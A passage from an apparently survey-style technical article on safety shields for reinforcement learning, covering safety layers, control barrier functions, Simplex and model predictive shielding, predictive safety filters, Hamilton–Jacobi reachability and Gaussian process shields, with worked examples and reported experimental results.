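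Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mainly aim to build a shield when nobody knows the exact probabilities. They run a simulator many times for each action in each state and count the outcomes. If an action leads to a fall in 10 of 100 trials, the standard 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 falls in 10,000 trials, it narrows to about 9.4% to 10.6%. Their intervals have to be somewhat wider because they want 95% confidence that all of them are correct at once.

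The intervals define a set of possible models, and the shield enforces the failure limit in the worst of them. The true model is in the set with 95% confidence. If it is, any policy the shield accepts keeps the probability of failure within the limit, both during training and afterwards.

Counting outcomes in trials can't prove that an outcome is impossible. An action that never caused a fall in 10,000 trials might still cause one fall in a million. The researchers therefore assume either that the designer knows which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability.

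The experiments compared the robust shield with one that knew the true probabilities and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. The six tasks were two versions each of *Pac-Man*, a gridworld with bombs, and a video streaming problem. The number of trials per action and state ranged from 10 to 20,000. With few trials, the shield that treated frequencies as exact often earned a high reward but frequently broke the failure limit. The robust shield met the limit in the tests but earned less. In a version of *Pac-Man* where the player's moves sometimes go wrong, a small number of trials left so much uncertainty that the program couldn't construct a robust shield. With more trials, the robust shield's reward came close to that of the shield that knew the true probabilities.

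The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. Four of the six tasks allowed failure in up to half of all episodes, and each measurement used only 15 episodes, far too few to check the 5% limit in ordinary *Pac-Man* or the 1% limit in one of the gridworlds.

The method also needs a lot of data. The shield's model of *Pac-Man* has 4,624 states, so trying one action 20,000 times in each state would take more than 92 million trials, some of them starting next to a ghost. Without a simulator, a physical robot would have to try dangerous actions repeatedly before it had a shield.

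### Learning the probabilities while acting

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to make data collection safer by using a provisional shield from the start. The designer lists each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. While the agent learns its task, the program counts how often each outcome occurs, and every 1,000 episodes it updates its probability estimates and computes a new shield.

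By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can still have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. It doesn't track the risk from earlier steps, so the 5% risk limit applies to each decision, and the total risk over an episode can be higher.

Uncertainty about an action's risk makes it hard to explore safely. Suppose the data show only that the risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that could show the true risk is acceptable, say 12%. An optimistic shield uses the 10% estimate and allows the action, which produces the missing data but may cause accidents.

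Brorholt and colleagues use the robust attitude by default, but at 5% of steps, or five times on average in a 100-step episode, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. When they restricted these choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. However, exploring outside the shield means that nothing guarantees safety during training.

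Each environment had between 202 and 2,000 states, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. In one environment, a spacecraft-like agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The final policies performed as follows:

| Shield in the gravity environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
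| Adaptive, looking 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive, looking 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive, looking 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With the default look-ahead of 100 steps, the adaptive shield was about as safe as one with perfect information, but the agent earned less than half the reward. Looking further ahead improved safety and reduced the reward further. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a higher-reward road where it may slip into an unsafe state. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the higher-reward road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

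The robust attitude didn't always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft collision task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the default settings. The other aircraft moved at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous actions. Once the agent found an imperfect route, the estimates for that route became more precise and its worst-case risk fell. A safer but unexplored route still looked worse, so the shield kept the agent away from it.

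More frequent updates didn't solve the problem either. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced unsafe episodes from 8.2% to zero but also cut the reward from 12.92 to −2.32. In an environment where the agent has to walk around a predator, more frequent updates increased unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7% and cut the reward from 6.06 to −10.74.

The default method for estimating probabilities gives no statistical guarantee when the data are limited. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals that contain the true model with a stated confidence, but these needed more data and sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find any action that met its 95% standard.

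## Safety layers that make the smallest safe change

The shields computed from finite models check a list of actions one by one. A robot that can set its acceleration to any value between −1 and 1 has infinitely many actions, so they can't be listed. A safety layer instead calculates the acceptable action nearest to the one the policy proposed. This requires an estimate of how an action will change each quantity that must stay within limits.

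In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) learn this estimate from data. One intended use is data centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits even while the agent is still learning.

### Learning how the action moves a safety signal

A safety signal is a measured quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit. Dalal and colleagues approximate its next value as

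next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)·a

where a is the action and g(s) is the sensitivity, or how much the signal changes per unit of action in state s. If the action has several components, g(s) has one number for each, and g(s)·a is the sum of the products. A small neural network calculates g(s) from the state. The sensitivity can therefore vary between states, but within any one state the model is a straight line.

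To train the network, the researchers let an agent act at random for 1,000 episodes and recorded the signal before and after each step. Since training needs only data on single steps, an operator could instead use old logs from any controller, human or automatic. A network with one layer of ten units was enough for every task.

The network predicted the signal more accurately when the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode than when the agent chose a new action at every step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. Dalal and colleagues conclude that varied data matter more than a low prediction error.

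### The nearest action within the limit

At every step, the layer solves

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖²  subject to  current signal + g(s)·a′ ≤ C  for every signal

where a is the policy's action, a′ is the action the machine executes, and C is the signal's limit. This is a quadratic program, which a general solver can handle. If at most one limit affects the answer at a time, there is also an exact formula:

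λ = max(0, (current signal + g·a − C) / (g·g))

a′ = a − λ·g

The numerator is the model's prediction of how far the signal will exceed its limit. If it is negative, the multiplier λ is zero and the action passes unchanged.

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the policy proposes an action of 0.5. The predicted signal is 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is 0.05 above the limit. The multiplier is 0.05/0.2² = 1.25, and the corrected action is 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. With that action, the predicted signal is 0.9.

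When there are several controls, the layer makes the largest changes to those that affect the signal most. If the machine has a second control, also set to 0.5, with a sensitivity of 0.1, the predicted signal is 1.0 and the multiplier is 0.1/0.05 = 2. The layer therefore cuts the first control by 0.4 and the second by 0.2.

These calculations are very fast. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured 0.8 milliseconds per action with the layer and 0.5 without it. Dalal and colleagues had first tried a more flexible neural network that took both the state and the action as inputs. It also produced safe actions, but finding each one required a slow and sometimes unstable search. The layer's formula is also differentiable almost everywhere, so gradients can pass through it during training and affect how the policy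 learns.

### Balls and spaceships

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that follows a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fires thrusters to steer a spaceship to a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends as soon as the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall. The ball's region and the ship's corridor are each 1 wide. To allow for inertia, the layer started correcting actions when the ball was 0.1 from the edge or the ship was 0.05 from a wall.

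The researchers trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and ran an evaluation episode after each training episode to check for violations. With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the ten seeds for any task.

The alternative was reward shaping, here a penalty for coming close to a boundary. With each of the six penalty-zone widths tested, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. The best width differed from task to task, with no clear pattern. On the spaceship tasks, DDPG learned to reach the target only with the safety layer. Without it, the ship kept hitting walls, which ended the episode before it could find the reward.

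The test conditions favoured the layer, because the boundaries were fixed, the motion was simple and there were at most three controls. The count of zero violations also excludes the random episodes that supplied the training data, and those episodes could end in violations. Krasowski and colleagues class the method as offering probabilistic rather than hard guarantees, because a learned model can fail to detect an unsafe action.

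### Two limits at once

The formula corrects the action for the signal with the largest multiplier and ignores the rest. This can fail when a robot drives into a corner. Suppose its distance signals for the two walls are both 0.85, with limits of 0.9. Each control affects only the corresponding signal, with a sensitivity of 0.2. If the policy proposes controls of 0.5 and 0.45, the predicted signals are 0.95 and 0.94. The formula reduces the first control to 0.25 but leaves the second at 0.45, so the robot still comes too close to the second wall. The full quadratic program would reduce both to 0.25.

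Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their tasks. They also suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal, but they tried this only briefly.

With several agents, more than one limit is usually active, because a possible collision restricts both agents involved. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) extends the layer to three agents that move to separate targets without colliding. It uses a general solver, which handles any number of limits but finds no solution when no action satisfies them all.

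Their remedy is to let the solver exceed a limit at a high price:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² + ρ·(total excess over the limits)

If the weight ρ is large enough, this gives the same answer as the original problem whenever that problem has a solution. When there is no solution, it finds an action that the model predicts will exceed the limits only slightly.

Under normal conditions, neither version allowed a collision. The researchers then ran two stress tests, one in which agents could start in unsafe positions and one in which a random disturbance pushed them after every step. Situations with no solution played a part in 20.9% of episodes in the first test and 56.7% in the second. The average numbers of collisions over 8,000 training episodes were:

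| Safety layer | Unsafe starts | Random disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174,267 | 194,844 |
| Strict limits | 27,210 | 112,190 |
| Limits that can give way | 3,977 | 3,899 |

The flexible version prevented about 98% of collisions, but roughly one still occurred for every two episodes. With unsafe starts, it earned less reward than using no safety layer (−136 compared with −94).

Dalal and colleagues' formula also ignores the range of the controls. If the signal in the single-control example had reached 1.15, the formula would return an action of −1.25. If the control can't go below −1, the signal would only fall to 0.95, which is still above the limit.

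### Looking only one step ahead

The most serious weakness of these layers is that they predict only one step ahead. A robot heading for a pillar at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. If the layer acts every tenth of a second, even a perfect one-step prediction shows no collision until the pillar is 0.2 metres away.

The linear model has no term for what happens when the action is zero. When the action is an acceleration, a coasting robot has an action of zero, so the model predicts that its distance from the pillar won't change.

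Dalal and colleagues recognise that some actions have long-term effects, but argue that in the systems they have in mind, a correction over one or a few steps is enough if the limit includes some slack. This slack has to be large enough for the robot to stop from the highest speed it might reach. A fixed margin of 2 metres would be safe for this robot at 2 metres per second, but it would also keep the robot 2 metres from every pillar at 0.5 metres per second, when it needs only 12.5 centimetres to stop.

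### Results on harder tasks

*GUARD* tested the layer on nine robots that had to reach goals while avoiding eight hazards. The policy trained without constraints for the first third of the run, which supplied data for the safety model. The baseline was TRPO with no safety method.

| Robot | Cost without layer | Cost with layer | Reward without layer | Reward with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.7 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
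| Three-joint arm | 23.9 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Point | 7.5 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Swimmer | 11.4 | 4.4 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Six-joint arm | 15.0 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| One-legged hopper | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Humanoid | 8.2 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Two-legged walker | 9.8 | 12.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Four-legged ant | 8.0 | 46.0 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

The layer reduced every robot's reward, and it raised the cost for all four robots with legs. *GUARD* used only two seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the same four robots also did worse with the layer in a second set of tests, where the hazards chased them, while the other five did better. *GUARD* attributes the failures to the linear model, which becomes inaccurate when a robot's motion is highly nonlinear.

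Zhang and colleagues tested the layer on six tasks with five seeds and found that it reduced violations but never came close to eliminating them. In a task where a four-legged robot had to obey a speed limit, the share of unsafe steps fell from 95.3% to 12.7%. It fell from 48.4% to 18.8% for a drone following a path, and barely changed on a Safety Gym task, from 5.4% to 5.2%. The researchers attribute the remaining violations to both the linear approximation and the one-step horizon.

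The test put the layer at a disadvantage, because its only signal was a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. This cost stays at 0 until the violation happens, whereas a temperature or a distance changes gradually as danger approaches. The results are therefore a fair guide to connecting the layer directly to a standard benchmark cost, but not to how well it works with a suitable signal.

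Zhang and colleagues' own method replaces the linear model with a learned estimate of long-term cost and also trains the policy to avoid that cost. In the speed-limit task, 0.6% of its steps were unsafe, compared with 38.9% when they kept the correction but trained the policy on reward alone. Such corrections seem to work much better when the policy's action is already close to a safe one.

### Control barrier functions

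A control barrier function deals with the one-step problem by limiting how quickly the machine may approach danger. The designer writes a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the region where the machine must stay and negative outside it. The shield then requires, at every moment,

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and k is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 0.2 metres. If it always moves at the highest permitted speed, its distance after t seconds is the starting distance times e^(−kt), which never reaches zero.

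*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how this condition improves on earlier ones. Some earlier conditions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop the robot from moving any closer to the wall. The newer condition also helps if a model error pushes the machine out of the region. Outside the region, h is negative, so −k·h is positive and h has to increase, which brings the machine back.

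For a machine whose state changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)·a, the shield solves

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖²  subject to  ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·G(x)·a′ ≥ −k·h(x)

Here ∇h describes how h changes with each part of the state x, f describes what the machine does when the action is zero, and G describes the effect of the action. The limit is again linear in the action. With one limit and unrestricted controls, a formula much like the safety layer's gives the smallest safe change. Unlike Dalal and colleagues' model, this one accounts for coasting, through f.

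Choosing h takes care. If the policy sets the robot's acceleration, the distance to the pillar is a poor choice, because its rate of change depends on the current speed and not on the acceleration. The condition would then contain no action to correct. Ames and colleagues solve this with an extended condition that also covers the second derivative of h. For the pillar, the designer can instead subtract the stopping distance:

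h = distance − v²/2b

where v is the speed and b is the strongest possible braking. With b = 1, the condition becomes

acceleration ≤ k·h/v − 1

At 2 metres per second with k = 0.5, the robot may coast when it is 6 metres from the pillar, because h is 4 and the limit is 0. At 3 metres, h is 1 and the robot must brake at 0.75 metres per second squared. At 2 metres, h is 0 and it must brake as hard as it can. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative, so the shield always has a safe action available in those states. A larger k makes the shield more permissive. With k = 2, for example, the robot could still coast at 3 metres.

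Ames and colleagues give a general method for constructing barrier functions. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and sets the barrier function h to the smallest safety margin that would occur if the machine performed that manoeuvre from now on. Shields with backup controllers use the same idea but plan the manoeuvre several steps ahead while the machine runs. Ames and colleagues also demonstrate barrier functions on a simulated two-legged robot that has to place its feet on stepping stones, and on small wheeled robots that keep to a lane and follow another robot at a safe distance.

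Under mild conditions, if some controller can keep the machine inside a closed and bounded region, the function h that describes that region is a valid barrier function. The method therefore doesn't force the designer to choose a smaller region than necessary.

### Barrier functions during learning

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined barrier functions with a learning agent. Since their agent acts in separate steps, the condition is

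h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state)

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the safety margin may shrink by at most 10% per step.

The designer supplies a rough model of the machine. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, learns the model's errors from data. The shield then subtracts two standard deviations from the predicted margin, for 95% confidence. For example, if the current margin is 0.25, the next one must be at least 0.225. If an action has a predicted margin of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the shield treats the margin as 0.20 and corrects the action. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 0.02, the shield treats the margin as 0.26 and allows the same action.

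If no action satisfies the condition, the shield chooses the one with the smallest shortfall. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the shortfall is never more than ε, h stays above −ε/η with the stated confidence. Small shortfalls can add up. With η = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 at every step could take the machine 0.1 outside its region.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, although the model's values for the pendulum's mass and length were both 40% too high. In the other, it controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours, with a model that left out drag and was inaccurate about the other drivers. There were no violations in either task during training, whereas without the shield almost every car-following trial had collisions, even late in training.

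In the car task, one of the two learning algorithms never found a good policy, but the shield still kept the car safe. The pendulum was an easier test than the 40% error suggests. Its motor was more than three times as strong as needed to hold the pendulum at the edge of the safe region, so the shield could correct mistakes late.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume they are given a region in which the machine can stay. Without one, the machine may reach states where no action is safe.

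### Finding and adapting the function

If a machine's equations are polynomials, a program can search for a polynomial h and prove that it satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues cite work that did this for lane keeping and cruise control. A designer can also write h by hand. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a safety layer to a PPO policy for Safety Gym robots. The layer is based on a designed "safety index", which plays a similar role to h.

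Other researchers train a neural network to represent h. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys this field, including learning from expert demonstrations. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) uses a function of both state and action, so the shield can evaluate an action without a separate model of the machine's motion.

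A learned function may satisfy the condition at every state in its training data and still violate it at states in between. If the network overestimates the margin near a pillar, the shield lets the robot approach too fast, and the proof no longer applies. A guarantee requires a separate check of the whole region, which becomes harder as the number of state variables grows.

*Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also covers adaptive barrier functions, which adjust the condition while the machine runs, for example when a drone picks up a load of unknown weight. The designer still has to state how large the unknown quantity could be, because the shield must keep the drone safe even before the condition adjusts.

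## Backup controllers and look-ahead

A control barrier function needs a formula for the safety margin in every state, and for many machines nobody can write one. Other shields rely on a backup controller. Before the machine acts, the shield checks whether the backup controller could still bring it to safety afterwards.

### A capable controller and a simple one

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture for control software that is too complicated to verify. It combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering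 wheels and two sets of brakes.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps F-16 fighter jets from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

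The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, behind doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then accepted an intervention as justified only if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last moment the manoeuvre could work.

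Simplex also lets engineers retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof, because the proof covers the simple controller and the decision module, not the policy.

### How early the shield must act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres. If the shield makes a decision every half second, the car covers another 10 metres at that speed between decisions. The shield must brake at any decision where less than 50 metres remain. If it didn't brake at 45 metres, the car would be 35 metres away at the next decision, too close to stop.

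The policy might also change the car's speed during that half second. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, the distances are:

| Action for the next half second | Distance covered | Stopping distance afterwards | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 10.4 m | 46.2 m | 56.6 m |
| Keep the same speed | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 9.75 m | 36.1 m | 45.9 m |

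A shield that uses only the current state has to allow for the worst action, so it would brake at 56.6 metres whatever the policy proposes. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule of this type, which shrinks the region from which the fallback controller can recover by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long each step lasts. A shield that predicts the effect of the proposed action can let the car keep its speed until 50 metres, or brake gently until 45.9.

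A formula is enough for a car on a straight road. For more complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two options. Engineers can compute a safe region in advance, which makes the check very fast, but the region they can prove safe may be much smaller than the true safe set. Alternatively, the shield can simulate the fallback controller while the machine runs. The simulation covers only the current situation and can end once the simulated machine reaches a small region where it can stay safe, such as a parked position for a car, a circling path for an aircraft or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. However, predictions generally become less accurate the further ahead they go.

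Other vehicles make the check harder because nobody knows exactly what they will do. The shield in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calculates all the positions each vehicle could reach. It switches to the safety controller if the car's set of positions overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, applied the simulation approach to learned policies. At every step, the shield does the following:

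1. It predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to.
2. From there, it simulates the fallback controller for up to N steps.
3. It allows the action if the simulated machine reaches a region where it can stay safe without passing through a failure state. Otherwise the fallback controller acts.

The safety proof uses induction to show that the system stays in states from which the fallback controller can recover. When the shield rejects an action, it can still use the escape it verified earlier. Computing time grows in proportion to the look-ahead length N, and if the simulation takes too long, the shield can safely reject the action.

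Bastani's fallback controller combines a recovery policy, which is meant to bring the machine to a safe resting state, with a simple stabilising controller that keeps it there. For a walking robot, the recovery policy would slow it from a run to a standstill, and the stabilising controller would keep it upright. The recovery policy can be a neural network because the shield checks its plan each time. The learned policy takes over again as soon as its next action passes the check, so the robot doesn't have to stop completely during an override.

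Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. In 200-step runs, the learned policy was perfectly safe without the shield and travelled further than the shielded one. Bastani then ran the same policies for 1,000 steps, longer than the runs they had trained on. The safety rate dropped to almost zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it. A version of the shield with no recovery policy was also safe, but the cart barely moved because it could not leave the small region around its resting states.

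This result supports using a shield when conditions differ from training, but it comes from one machine with four state variables. Bastani also assumed the machine's motion was known exactly and had no randomness. The safe region around the upright position came from approximate equations, so the formal guarantee did not strictly apply even in the test.

Later versions relax or extend parts of the method. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) handles random disturbances. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to recover along the route that earns the most reward, according to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025).

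Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even a Simplex system can work without verifying its fallback controller in advance. The system checks plans at run time instead. If the fallback controller fails to produce a safe new plan, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft never collided.

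### Searching for a safe plan

Simulating a single fallback controller can make a shield too cautious. If the controller can only brake, the shield stops the car 50 metres from a broken-down lorry even when the next lane is empty. A predictive safety filter searches for any plan that keeps the car safe, including a lane change. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter solve this problem at each step:

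minimise the distance between a′₀ and a

subject to a′₀, a′₁, …, a′_N₋₁ keeping every predicted state within its limits and ending in a known safe region

Here a is the policy's action and a′₀ is the first action of the plan. The machine executes only a′₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. If some safe plan begins with a, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter changes it as little as possible, as a safety layer does, but looks ahead N steps instead of one.

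Sometimes the filter can't find a new full-length plan. If the previous plan had 20 steps and the machine has carried out one of them, the other 19 still lead to the safe region. The filter can therefore plan over 19 steps, then 18, and so on, until it finds a full-length plan or the machine reaches the safe region.

If the model is wrong, the machine may not end up where the old plan predicted, so the filter tightens the limits for later steps. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's experiment, the limits were 2% tighter one step ahead and 38% tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. The filter also avoids plans that pass through states and actions where its model is too uncertain. If the model's errors stay within the assumed bounds with a given probability, the machine stays within its limits with that probability.

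In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging straight down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180, without passing 185. The filter started with data only from around the hanging position. It computed its plans in real time, and the pendulum reached upright after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. As the model improved, the filter intervened less. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. The researchers used simulations to choose how much to tighten the constraints, so the result depends on those simulations being representative.

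Small errors outside the assumed bounds can still leave the filter with no valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem whose limits can be relaxed, as in Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' safety layer, so that it always has a solution. The resulting plans bring the machine back towards states where the original filter works.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

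All these shields may reject a safe action because their fallback controller is too limited or their plans are too short. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids this by computing how safe each state is under the best possible behaviour. The designer defines a margin l(s), such as the distance to an obstacle, which is negative in failure states. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from state s onwards.

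For the car at 20 metres per second, V is the distance to the obstacle minus 40 metres. At 60 metres, V is 20, because the car can stop with 20 metres to spare. At 30 metres, V is −10, so a collision is certain.

When there is no such formula, a program can compute V from the recursion

V(s) = min( l(s), max over actions of V(next s) )

The smallest future margin is the lower of the current margin and the smallest margin from the next state onwards. The program starts with V = l everywhere and applies this recursion to all states until the values stop changing.

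Consider a robot that moves towards a wall in whole squares. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one square per step or keep it the same, and then it moves at the new speed. It can't drive backwards. At a speed of 3, braking moves it 2 squares, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 squares to stop. The recursion gives:

| Pass | V at 5 squares, speed 3 | V at 2 squares, speed 3 |
|---|---|---|
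| Start | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |

Each pass takes one more step into account. When the robot is 5 squares from the wall, it can stop with 2 to spare, but at 2 squares it will hit the wall whatever it does.

The shield allows an action if V in the next state is at least a small number ε, and otherwise executes the action that leads to the highest V. With exact values and ε = 0, this is the least-restrictive shield that Hsu and colleagues describe. For the car, it gives the same 50-metre threshold as before if the policy's action keeps the car's speed constant. In practice, the designer sets ε above zero to allow for errors in V.

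The obstacle to using this method is the number of states. A program that divides each state variable into 100 values must store 10,000 numbers for two variables and a trillion for six, which takes about 4 terabytes at four bytes per number. A simulated one-legged hopper with 11 variables would need 10²² numbers. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) control a robot hand with 16 joints, whose positions and speeds alone would need 10⁶⁴ numbers. Neural networks can learn approximate safety values for such machines, even from images, but without the safety guarantee.

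### Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

Model predictive shielding avoids storing values for every state but still needs a model of the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that learns this model while the agent trains. It uses Gaussian processes to learn the machine's motion from scratch, whereas Cheng and colleagues had used them to correct a rough model. The designer supplies a simple fallback controller and a region in which that controller can keep the machine indefinitely.

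Each state variable has its own Gaussian process, which predicts how the variable will change in one step. The shield predicts the result of the policy's action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, carrying the uncertainty forward at each step. It surrounds each predicted state with a zone that extends about 3.8 standard deviations in every direction, whereas Cheng and colleagues subtracted two. It allows the action only if no zone contains a failure state and the last zone lies entirely within the fallback controller's region.

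A zone of this size corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per step. The risks add up to at most 2% over a 200-step episode and 10% over 1,000 steps. A shield that enforced the same limit by random sampling would have to simulate about 46,000 escapes before every action.

The bound assumes that the Gaussian processes' error estimates are correct and that the predictions are roughly normally distributed. In the obstacle tasks, the predictions failed a normality test at every step from 12 to 20. With 5,000 samples, such a test detects even small deviations, so the failures don't show that the zones were badly wrong. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on the tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most.

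The experiments covered ten tasks with five runs each. At the end of training, the new shield had a perfect safety record in all of them. The table shows the average reward in five of the tasks, with the safety rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

| Task | Gaussian process shield | Model predictive shielding | Dynamic version | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving the cart | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
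| Drive up a mountain without hitting a wall behind | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Go around one obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Go around several obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Hop on one leg | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The new shield had the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods in five tasks and tied for the highest in two more. Three of the five wins, all in obstacle tasks, were well within the margin of error. The older shields had the advantage of exact models and no noise or disturbances, so matching them with a learned model is a good result.

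The hopping result is much weaker than its score of 1,000 suggests. The shield overrode the policy at every step, so the score is only the reward for standing upright for 1,000 steps. The fallback controller's region was so small that the shield treated nearly every state as unrecoverable. The researchers also estimated that region from 256 simulated runs per candidate size instead of proving it safe.

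Violations occurred early in training, before the learned model was accurate, so a physical robot would need another safeguard at the start. The policy trains mostly inside the learned model, where it can try unsafe actions without harming anything.

The method is also slow. In a timing test on the pole task, choosing an action took 1.65 seconds with a 20-step look-ahead and 6.5 seconds with 100 steps. Sampling 5,000 escapes took 35.6 and 115.8 seconds, respectively. A real pole would fall before the shield finished computing, although the delay might be acceptable for a slow process such as heating. Goodall and Belardinelli expect the computation to become demanding above about 20 state variables.

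### Knowledge, speed and caution

| Method | What the designer must supply | Computation per decision | Main source of excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a precomputed region | Model, verified fallback controller and its safe region | One quick check | The region is smaller than the true safe set |
| Model predictive shielding | Exact model, fallback controller and small safe region | One simulation of N steps | The fallback controller misses other escapes |
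| Predictive safety filter | Model with error bounds and small safe region | A search over N-step plans | Limits tighten along the plan |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Exact model and definition of failure | A lookup, after a very large advance computation | None, if the values are exact |
| Gaussian process shield | Fallback controller, its safe region and data | N predictions with uncertainty | Uncertain predictions and a small safe region |

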